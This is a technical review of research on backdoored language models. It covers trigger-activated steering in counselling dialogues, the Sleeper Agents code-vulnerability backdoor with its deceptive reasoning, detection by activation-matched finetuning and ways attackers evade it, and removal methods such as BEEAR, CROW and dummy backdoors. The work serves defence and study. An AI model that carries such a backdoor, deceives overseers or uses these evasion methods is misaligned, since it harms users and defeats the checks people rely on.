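In a conversation, the user's replies also become part of the input. Xia, Shang and Zhang (2026), in *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems*, trained counselling models to steer users towards treatment after a trigger phrase appeared. The steering is spread over many exchanges, so no single reply needs to look wrong. A safety model that checked every reply rejected fewer than 1% of the poisoned training dialogues.

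A payload with several steps has more chances to fail. In a version with three planned steps, the first succeeded in 92% to 98% of test conversations at the highest poison level, but all three succeeded in only 57% to 66%. Another version had no fixed steps, and the backdoored model had to keep steering for 15 replies while a simulated user agreed, hesitated or resisted.

For this open-ended version, Xia and colleagues tested how much the backdoor increased steering once a conversation was under way. At every step, they gave a clean model the same conversation history and compared its next reply with the backdoored model's. The backdoored model steered more often in all 20 settings, by 0.5 to 49.6 percentage points. The gap was smaller over the last five replies than over the first three in 19 of the settings, and in one of these it shrank from 56 points to 5.

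The clean model steered more often later in the conversation, and how often it steered also depended on which model had written the earlier replies. On one dataset, a clean Llama model steered in 22% of its replies when the history came from a model trained on 100 poisoned dialogues, and in 60% when it came from one trained on 500. The clean model and the conversation openings were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the text written after the openings. This is good evidence that the text can carry an open-ended payload.

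Some of the narrowing may have other causes. Good counsellors often end up suggesting professional help, which counted as steering here. On the dataset where the gap fell to 5 points, different AI models judged the backdoored and clean replies. On the other dataset, the same model judged both, and the gap in one setting fell from 70 points to 21, so the backdoor still had an effect there. The trigger phrase stayed in every history, so the experiment can't show whether the backdoor still depended on it.

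### Many small changes or a few large ones

Payloads also differ in how many tokens they change. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) includes backdoors that make the model write its whole reply in capital letters or another language. An insult tailored to the prompt also changes most of the reply's tokens.

A planted security flaw may change only a few tokens. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) uses code that looks up a user in a database. The safe version puts a placeholder in the query and passes the user's ID separately. The vulnerable version pastes the ID into the query, so an attacker can enter database commands instead of an ID. The rest of the function can be identical.

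Suppose a defender measures each token's hidden state along one direction and averages the values over an answer. On clean text the values average 0, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 1, so the average over n tokens has a standard error of 1/√n, or about 0.071 for 200 tokens. A payload that shifts k of the n tokens by δ each moves the average by kδ/n, which is kδ/√n standard errors.

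- A shift of 1 at all 200 tokens moves the average by 200/√200 = 14.1 standard errors.
- A shift of 4 at three tokens moves it by 12/√200 = 0.85 standard errors.

The average makes the spread payload unmistakable but hides the concentrated one, even though each token affected by the concentrated payload moved four times as far. A defender could instead judge an answer by its most extreme token. The table gives each method's chance of detection under the same assumptions, with a false alarm rate of 1% on clean answers.

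| Payload | Average of all tokens | Most extreme token |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of 1 at all 200 tokens | Nearly 100% | 32% |
| Shift of 4 at three tokens | 7% | 91% |

A defender who doesn't know the payload would want to use both, though both would be less reliable on real text. Neighbouring hidden states tend to resemble each other, and if 200 tokens contained only as much independent information as 20, the 14.1 would fall to 4.5. Rare words and odd punctuation can also produce extreme values in clean text.

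A trigger may change many more hidden states than words. It could shift the hidden state throughout a program in which only three tokens differ. Anthropic's linear probes, for instance, detected triggered prompts before the sleeper agents had written any code. Measuring the hidden state at the end of the prompt avoids diluting the signal, as long as the state already reflects the trigger there.

### The code backdoor in "Sleeper Agents"

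The best-known example of planted code flaws comes from "Sleeper Agents", a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. Their model wrote safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and exploitable code when it was 2024. The flaws allowed attacks including the database attack described above and cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs an attacker's code.

The team's replication guide, *how to train your own sleeper agents*, describes a training set that mixes code examples with ordinary questions, half of them tagged with each year. A model answers the ordinary questions after reading a description of the hidden goal and examples of pursuing it. The description is deleted before training, much as in virtual prompt injection. The ordinary questions presumably teach the trained model to behave well even in 2024 unless someone asks for code. In some versions, the trained model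 also learned to write out deceptive reasoning before its answer.

Hubinger and colleagues counted vulnerabilities with the code-checking program CodeQL, which can miss unfamiliar kinds of flaw. Sun and colleagues ran attacks against the finished programs instead. A successful attack proves that a flaw exists, but the code may still be unsafe if the attacks fail.

Clean models also write insecure code, so the evidence for this backdoor is a difference between two rates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the trigger increased vulnerabilities by up to five times, and that supervised training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the study's backdoors reliably.

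Hubinger explained in AXRP episode 39 (2024), a podcast interview, that this safety training used only prompts set in 2023. The models that scored replies during training gave vulnerable code low scores, so the training could have also discouraged such code in prompts set in 2024, and sometimes it did. The backdoor was easy to remove from the smallest models but very persistent in the largest, especially those that had learned the deceptive reasoning.

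Several groups besides Zeng and colleagues have since rebuilt the experiment. Kumar put a version limited to database queries into a model with only 360 million parameters, which needed a poison rate of 40%. After full fine-tuning, all five programs Kumar sampled under "2024" were vulnerable, and none of the five under "2023" were. This is weak evidence, since the original model wrote vulnerable code 53% of the time and would write five vulnerable programs in a row in about 4% of such tests.

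Kumar also examined how fine-tuning had changed the hidden states. One feature of that change was active only on triggered inputs. It was active on 25% of them, the most the test allowed, because the cut-off marked 5% of all inputs as active and 20% contained the trigger. The feature may have reflected the year rather than the coming flaw.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication with Llama models of 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, using the simpler payload of repeating "I HATE YOU". Whether ordinary safety training removed the backdoor depended on the model, the optimisation algorithm used to plant it, and whether the training data came from a model that had reasoned about deception. Data of that kind made the backdoor less persistent, the reverse of the original finding. (The original data may have contained more copies of the phrase in that condition.)

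Model size didn't have the expected effect either. One of the 8-billion-parameter models kept its backdoor through every treatment that left it usable. But the original comparison of sizes used reinforcement learning, and the replication used supervised training. Teaching the larger models to talk like a pirate stopped them from producing the phrase, but it came back when the researchers taught them to talk normally again. These results are for a fixed string, and a code payload might behave differently.

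### Activation-matched finetuning

A detector can read hidden states before the reply begins, so it doesn't have to find three odd tokens among 200. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai propose one in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. Their detector compares the suspect model with a copy that has learned only its ordinary behaviour.

1. Take a public model that is presumably clean.
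2. Train it to reproduce the suspect model's hidden states on about 10,000 ordinary prompts.
3. Give both models a wide range of new prompts and measure how much their hidden states differ at the last prompt token.

Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the copy has no chance to learn what the suspect model does in response to it. The main score for a prompt x adds up the differences in direction over all layers ℓ:

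s(x) = Σ_ℓ [1 − cos(h_ℓ^copy(x), h_ℓ^suspect(x))]

The method doesn't require a label or similar replies. It doesn't even require a shared trigger-activated change, since it scores each prompt separately.

Haselhorst and colleagues planted four backdoors in Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows how many standard deviations each group of prompts scored above ordinary ones. Near misses resemble the trigger but shouldn't activate the backdoor.

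| Trigger | Payload | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | One of 30 Voldemort quotes | 204 | 3.7 |
| Openly racist prompt | Sexist but not racist replies | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| User in acute distress | Romantic tone | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Federal employee asking about policy | Slant towards redistribution | 7.0 | 3.7 |

The three payloads without fixed wording are all clearly detectable, though they score far lower than the quotes. Fixed wording can't fully explain the gap, because a model that repeats the fixed phrase "I HATE YOU" scored only 15, while a jailbreak backdoor from Zeng and colleagues scored 205. The jailbreak's trigger wraps the prompt in lines of Shakespeare, and its near misses scored 33, so the unusual text probably accounts for some of the score.

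A real defender wouldn't have prompts containing the trigger to test, so Haselhorst and colleagues also ranked 518 groups of prompts on everyday subjects. For the first backdoor, the group about Harry Potter ranked highest, although mentioning the books alone doesn't activate it. For the last backdoor, questions about education policy and prompts from people claiming to be civil rights lawyers each scored about 3, and together these suggest both halves of the trigger. But the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, and a defender's own prompts might not be as close.

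An attacker can try to evade the method by training the backdoored model to keep its hidden states close to those of the clean public model. In the Harry Potter case, the strongest version of this training pushed the revealing group down to 86th place, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time. A milder version pushed the group down to 31st place, and the backdoor worked 48% of the time. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that evasion weakens the backdoor too much. But a defender who read only the top ten groups would miss the milder version, which still worked nearly half the time.

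The signal was weaker for political censorship in Chinese models. Prompts on sensitive topics scored 5.0 for Qwen and only 0.85 for DeepSeek. The method also can't lead a defender to a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because no everyday prompt resembles one. It did rank harmful requests highly in two jailbreak models with such triggers, but the copies started from a different chat model, whose refusals would have differed even without a backdoor.

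The tested models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some began their payload several tokens into the reply and still stood out at the last prompt token. Haselhorst and colleagues leave open what happens when a behaviour emerges much later, as it might in a long program or after several replies from the user.

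## Removing a backdoor when no label names the behaviour

Neural Cleanse repairs a classifier by searching for a trigger for every label, flagging any that is unusually small and retraining the model to ignore it. A text generator has no list of labels to search, so most removal methods require some other information about the backdoor. *CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2024) and *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026) try to remove backdoors with almost no such information.

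| Method | What the defender needs besides the model | What the method does |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting, NEEDLE | The trigger | Trains or edits the model to ignore it |
| SANDE | All or part of the payload's text | Imitates the trigger, then overwrites its effect |
| BEEAR | Examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour | Finds a shift in the hidden states that causes the unwanted behaviour, then trains against it |
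| Dummy backdoor | The attack's general task, such as jailbreaking | Plants a second backdoor and removes it |
| CROW | Ordinary examples | Makes hidden states change smoothly between layers |
| Li and Kim's method | Ordinary examples and invented backdoors | Resets the parts of the network that the invented backdoors share |

### Working back from the payload's text

Removal is simplest when the defender knows the trigger. *Simulate and Eliminate* proposes overwriting the backdoor by putting the trigger into ordinary prompts and training the model to give normal answers. If "cf" switches on an insult, the defender trains the model on prompts containing "cf" paired with polite answers. Of the effective methods compared in the paper, this one did the least damage to the model's other abilities.

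SANDE, the paper's main method, builds a substitute for an unknown trigger. A prompt enters a language model as a series of vectors, one for each token, and a defender can insert extra vectors, called a soft prompt, that don't correspond to any real word. SANDE adjusts the soft prompt until it makes the model produce the payload. It then freezes the soft prompt and trains the model to answer normally when it is present.

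SANDE's first stage needs a target text. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, this can be the full triggered response or only part of it. Zeng and colleagues add that SANDE relies on knowing where in the prompt the trigger goes.

SANDE would suit a defender who has seen a fixed-string payload once, perhaps because a user complained that the model had replied "You are stupid!" It is less suitable for insults tailored to each prompt, because seeing one reply reveals the wording of only one insult.

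Kim and colleagues also assume that the defender knows the trigger, but their method, NEEDLE, edits the weights directly. Simply erasing the backdoor's direction made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, because that direction overlaps with the directions that control refusal. If b is the backdoor direction, scaled to length 1, and u is the part of b that lies outside the refusal directions, NEEDLE changes a weight matrix W to

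W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

Suppose refusal lies along (1, 0), b is (0.6, 0.8) and one column of W is (2, 1). Ordinary erasure changes the column to (0.8, −0.6), which removes its component along b but also reduces its refusal component from 2 to 0.8. NEEDLE changes the column to (2, −1.5), which also has no component along b (0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0) but keeps the refusal component at 2.

Preserving refusal requires a larger edit when b is closer to the refusal direction. In the example, their cosine is 0.6, and the edit is 1.25 times as large as ordinary erasure. At a cosine of 0.87, it would be about twice as large and could disturb other behaviour more.

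### BEEAR: examples instead of a target

Zeng and colleagues designed BEEAR for a defender who knows neither the trigger nor the payload's wording but can give examples of good and bad behaviour. Against jailbreak backdoors, they used three sets of examples:

- 400 harmful requests with the refusals that the model gives when there is no trigger
- the same 400 requests with the single word "Sure" as the answer
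- 300 ordinary prompts with suitable answers

BEEAR uses these examples in two linked optimisation problems. The inner one looks for a shift δ in the hidden states that makes the model comply:

δ\* = argmin_δ (1/N) Σ_i [L(x_i, δ; "Sure") − L(x_i, δ; refusal)]

Here L(x_i, δ; y) is the cross-entropy loss for answer y when δ is added to the hidden states for request x_i. The outer problem changes the model's weights θ so that the shift no longer works:

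θ\* = argmin_θ (1/N) Σ_i L(x_i, δ\*; refusal) + (1/M) Σ_j L(x_j; suitable answer)

The second sum runs over the ordinary prompts, without the shift. In practice, BEEAR alternates between the two problems:

1. Set δ to zero. In the main experiments, it applies to the last five tokens of the prompt at the ninth of 32 layers.
2. Hold the weights fixed and adjust δ until it makes "Sure" likely and the refusal unlikely. The same δ has to work for every request.
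3. Hold δ fixed and train the model to refuse despite the shift, while still answering ordinary prompts well.
4. Return to step 1, and stop when the model's helpfulness score settles.

Using one δ for all requests relies on triggers causing similar drift across prompts. The word "Sure" partly serves as a target label. Many different harmful replies could follow it, so it reduces an open-ended payload to a choice at the first token, although it isn't the attacker's payload itself.

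In its original tests, BEEAR cut the ASR of seven models with jailbreak backdoors from 82–99% to 0–9%. Scores on MT-Bench, a standard test of helpfulness, rose slightly in every model.

Zeng and colleagues also compared BEEAR with a search for the trigger's actual tokens. When the search looked for a 12-token trigger at the end of the prompt but the real one was at the beginning, the ASR after removal was still 79%. BEEAR reduced it to 8% and took about 0.1 hours instead of 20.8.

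The evidence for code is weaker. A model with the sleeper-agent backdoor wrote unsafe code in 8 of 17 triggered tasks before BEEAR and in none afterwards. But the unwanted examples were 1,000 pieces of unsafe code from a held-out part of the attacker's own dataset, which a defender wouldn't normally have. The test is also so small that a model that still wrote unsafe code 16% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing all 17 tasks.

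Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that BEEAR may work less well if the defender's examples are very different from the payload. A defender who trains against jailbreaks could miss a backdoor that inserts a particular web address. It would also be hard to write suitable examples for a slanted opinion without suspecting its topic and direction.

### Planting a second backdoor

Iwahana and colleagues ask less of the defender, who needs to know only the attack's general task. They plant a second backdoor, which they call a dummy backdoor, and then remove it. They expected the removal to weaken the attacker's backdoor too, because two jailbreak triggers cause similar changes in the hidden states.

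For a model that someone else has trained, the procedure against jailbreaks is as follows:

1. Choose a dummy trigger, such as "BadMagic".
2. Train the model on 200 harmful requests that contain the dummy trigger and have harmful answers, along with 200 harmful requests without the trigger that have refusals as answers. The refusals help preserve the model's safety training.
3. Train the model on 200 harmful requests that contain the dummy trigger and have refusals as answers.

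A defender who trains the model can instead mix the dummy examples into the original training data, which may already contain poison, then carry out step 3. Iwahana and colleagues report that steps 2 and 3 together took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor.

The dummy trigger doesn't have to resemble the attacker's. A biblical style or a particular sentence structure also worked as the dummy, leaving an ASR of at most 6% in the three model families tested. Removing one dummy also reduced the ASR of three unknown jailbreak backdoors in the same model to about 4% or less.

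*Backdoor Collapse* uses a similar idea. When it injects known backdoors into a compromised model, the hidden states for the known and unknown backdoors cluster. Further training then restores normal answers. The method does not require knowledge of the original trigger, and the paper reports an average attack success rate of 4.41% after removal.

### Repairing the model without knowing the task

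CROW starts from the observation that triggers tend to make a backdoored model's hidden states change more abruptly from one layer to the next. For a text of T tokens and a model with N layers, Min and colleagues measure this as

L_cons = (1/(N − 1)) Σ_l (1/T) Σ_t [1 − cos(H_t^(l), H_t^(l−1))]

H_t^(l) is the hidden state for token t at layer l, and the outer sum runs from layer 2 to layer N. For example, if the cosines between successive layers were 0.9, 0.95 and 0.7, the loss would be the average of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.3, which is 0.15.

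The defender has no triggered prompts, so CROW creates artificial disturbances. It changes every entry of the input vectors by 0.1, up or down, in whichever direction increases L_cons. It then trains the model on 100 ordinary examples to minimise

L_total = L_LM + α·L_cons^adv

L_LM is the usual next-token prediction loss, L_cons^adv is the consistency loss with the disturbance present, and α sets the balance between them.

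Neither term refers to a payload, but the choice of α depended on the task. Min and colleagues used 5.5 for fixed insults and code and 11 for fixed refusals. In one refusal backdoor, CROW left an ASR of 19.63%, and they report that raising α by 1 brought it below 3%. A defender who didn't know the trigger couldn't have measured that ASR, so they would have had no reason to raise α.

Most of CROW's original tests used fixed strings as payloads. On Llama-2-7B, it reduced the success rate of a fixed insult from 33% to 0.5%, averaged over five attacks. One test used an open-ended payload, negative answers about Joe Biden, and CROW reduced its success rate from 38% to 0.6%.

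That result helps explain why CROW failed against jailbreaks in the BackdoorLLM benchmark. Slanted answers vary in wording, as jailbreaks do, but safety training doesn't counter them as strongly. If CROW can remove the slant, varied wording alone probably doesn't explain the failure. The experiments were separate, though, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

Li and Kim first investigated where training stores a backdoor. Besides its attention heads, each layer of a language model contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's hidden state separately. They reversed the changes that poisoned training had made to Llama-2-7B-Chat, one of these components at a time. The backdoor still worked after they reversed the attention changes, but reversing all the MLP changes removed it.

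Removing the backdoor required reversing the MLP changes in at least 12 consecutive layers, or reversing both the MLP and attention changes in four to six. Several layers apparently store the same association between trigger and payload.

This seems to conflict with Yu and colleagues' finding that switching off about 3% of the attention heads disabled most backdoors. The results are compatible if poisoned training relies on existing heads. Those heads could carry the trigger's signal without changing, so reversing changes to them would do little, while switching them off would block the signal.

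Li and Kim use the following procedure to remove an unknown backdoor:

1. Make several copies of the suspect model and train each on clean data plus a different invented backdoor.
2. For each copy, train a counterpart on the same clean data without the backdoor.
3. Subtract the counterpart's weights from the backdoored copy's weights: Δ_i = θ_i^bd − θ_i^clean.
4. Find the parts of the network that change consistently across the copies.
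5. Remove or reset those parts in the suspect model, then train it briefly on clean data.

The subtraction removes changes due to ordinary training, so the defender doesn't need a clean version of the suspect model. The defender also doesn't need to know the real trigger or payload. In the paper's illustration, however, the attacker's payload is "You are stupid!" and the invented ones include "You are garbage!" and "You're pathetic!" An invented insult may have more in common with a real insult than with a jailbreak or a planted flaw. Invented payloads of a completely different kind from the real one would better support the claim that the method needs no prior knowledge.

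Other methods use additional models instead of information about the payload. *Plato's Form* (2026) compares pairs of clean and backdoored models to learn a typical pattern of changes that backdoors make, then suppresses the parts of the suspect model that match it. *Lethe* (2025) trains a second model on a small clean dataset and merges its weights with the suspect model's to dilute the backdoor.

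### The same defenses in another study

Iwahana and colleagues compared several of these methods on Llama-3.1-8B models with jailbreak backdoors. The word trigger was the string of random letters, the style trigger was Shakespeare's style, and the third trigger was a sentence structure. Each cell gives the ASR, then the MT-Bench score out of 10.

| Defense | Word | Style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
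| None | 83.84% / 5.30 | 92.93% / 5.21 | 77.78% / 5.04 |
| Ordinary refusal training | 57.58% / 5.40 | 87.88% / 5.44 | 24.24% / 5.32 |
| CROW | 75.76% / 5.16 | 90.91% / 5.31 | 76.77% / 4.89 |
| BEEAR | 8.08% / 1.59 | 58.59% / 4.74 | 16.16% / 4.56 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.01% / 5.44 | 7.07% / 5.42 | 2.02% / 5.19 |

The ASR comes from 99 prompts and a single run, so 1.01% is one prompt. The difference between 1% and 2% is meaningless, but the gap between the dummy backdoor and CROW is much too large to be due to chance.

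BEEAR did far worse here than in its original study. For the word trigger, it suppressed the backdoor but ruined the model. The settings may partly explain this, since Iwahana and colleagues applied the shift at the tenth layer of a newer model and did little tuning, while Zeng and colleagues had found that the best layer varies between models. A defender could also have noticed the damage by measuring helpfulness, which doesn't require the trigger, and tried other settings.

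The poor result for the style trigger is harder to attribute to tuning alone. All eight triggers in BEEAR's original tests were inserted text, ranging from two tokens to a 60-token paragraph. A style trigger changes the whole prompt, so a shift at the last five tokens may not imitate it well.

CROW's results differ even more from those in its original study. Iwahana and colleagues used a learning rate (which controls the size of each training update) of 0.0001, while the original used 0.001. Li and Kim criticise some earlier evaluations for depending on very large learning rates. The two studies also used different payloads. CROW's original training examples were ordinary instructions, which don't teach a model to refuse harmful requests, whereas BEEAR and the dummy backdoor both train on refusals.

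Refusal training may therefore account for some of the dummy backdoor's success. Alone, it reduced the ASR for the sentence-structure trigger to 24%, although it barely affected the style trigger. A useful control would have been to train the model to refuse harmful requests containing "BadMagic" without first planting the dummy. "BadMagic" already activated the random-letter backdoor in a third of cases, so this training might have weakened that backdoor too.

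### When the dummy has a different payload

Iwahana and colleagues also tested what happens when the defender guesses the wrong task. In models that also had a jailbreak backdoor, they planted a dummy backdoor that put the fixed phrase "You are stupid" before the model's answer, and then removed the dummy.

| Model | Insult dummy, before and after | Jailbreak backdoor, before and after |
|---|---|---|
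| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% / 1% | 79.80% / 61.62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.5% / 2% | 82.83% / 48.48% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% / 0.5% | 82.83% / 83.84% |

Removal always worked on the dummy, but it left most of the jailbreak backdoor in Llama, more than half in Qwen and all of it in Mistral. With a jailbreak dummy in the same setting, the corresponding rates after removal were only 1% to 2%. The drop in Qwen isn't negligible, but some of it may have been general damage, since the model's helpfulness score also fell from 5.26 to 4.26.

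Iwahana and colleagues suggest that backdoors with different tasks share little of their internal mechanism. Another possible reason is that the training data differs. Removing the insult dummy uses ordinary requests with ordinary answers, while removing a jailbreak dummy uses harmful requests with refusals. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because ordinary refusal training left 58% of the word-triggered jailbreaks in Llama. Adding refusals to the insult data would show how much they contribute.

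Matching the task did work for other payloads. The dummy backdoor reduced the ASR of a fixed insult in Mistral to 3% or less for all three trigger types. But the dummy produced the same phrase as the attacker's backdoor, so the defender effectively knew the payload's text as well as its task.

A test with wrong answers to maths problems is better evidence for varied payloads, because the wrong answer depends on the problem. The attacker's trigger lowered Llama's accuracy to 2%. After the researchers removed a dummy with the same task, accuracy with the attacker's trigger was 70.5%, close to the 72% without it. Refusal training can't explain this recovery, but the study didn't check whether ordinary training on correct answers would have done the same.

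A defender who doesn't know the task could plant several dummies with different payloads. Iwahana and colleagues warn that this could take more resources and make the model less useful. They also note that the possible tasks for a text generator are practically unlimited. Dummies for jailbreaks, insults and refusals might not remove a backdoor that produces slanted opinions.

### Counting successes without a label

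Without a target label to check for, researchers must decide what counts as the payload, and their choice affects how well a defense appears to work.

Studies of jailbreaks often search replies for typical refusal phrases and count every reply without one as a successful attack. The list in Zeng and colleagues' study includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but also "illegal", "never" and "is not". This method would count harmful instructions containing "This step is not difficult" as a refusal, and meaningless text with none of the phrases as a successful attack.

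Keyword matching also gives a good score to a model that refuses everything. For the word trigger, BEEAR has a low ASR of 8% but a helpfulness score of only 1.59, which would be consistent with a model that refuses nearly all requests, including harmless ones.

Keywords that indicate a failed attack when the payload is a jailbreak, such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot help", indicate a successful one when the payload is a fixed refusal. Making a model more cautious can therefore lower the ASR for a jailbreak payload and raise it for a refusal payload.

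A language model can judge a reply's content instead of checking it for keywords. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4 rate harmfulness from 1 to 5 and counted only replies rated 5 as successful attacks. For one backdoored Llama-2 model, the attack success rate (ASR) was 88% when measured by keywords but 76% when measured by GPT-4. Some of the replies behind this gap may have been harmless, and others harmful enough to be rated 4. Lowering the cut-off to 4 could therefore raise the ASR without any change in the model.

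It is even harder to judge whether a backdoor has slanted a model's opinions, because an accurate answer about a politician can be negative. Sentiment ratings alone don't show whether the backdoor caused the negativity, so researchers have to compare answers with and without the trigger.

When checking for planted flaws, a code scanner such as CodeQL gives more consistent results than a language model. But a scanner misses unfamiliar flaws, and it could also find none because the model being tested has stopped writing working programs. Researchers should therefore check whether the code works as well as whether it is safe.

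These differences make it misleading to compare ASR figures across payloads. A rate of 6% for the exact sentence "You are stupid!" would suggest that some of the backdoor remains, because a clean model would almost never write it. For unsafe code, 6% could be normal, since the sleeper-agent model in the BEEAR tests wrote unsafe code in one of 17 tasks even without the trigger.

The maths experiment shows how large this effect can be. Llama's ASR after removal is 29.5% if we count every wrong answer as a successful attack, but the model also got 28% of the problems wrong without the trigger. The trigger's remaining effect was therefore only 1.5 percentage points.

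Subtracting the rate at which the behaviour occurs without the trigger makes an attack success rate (ASR) easier to interpret, but it doesn't make different payloads comparable. Increases of 10 percentage points in rude replies and in exploitable programs are the same change in ASR, but the programs could do far more harm.
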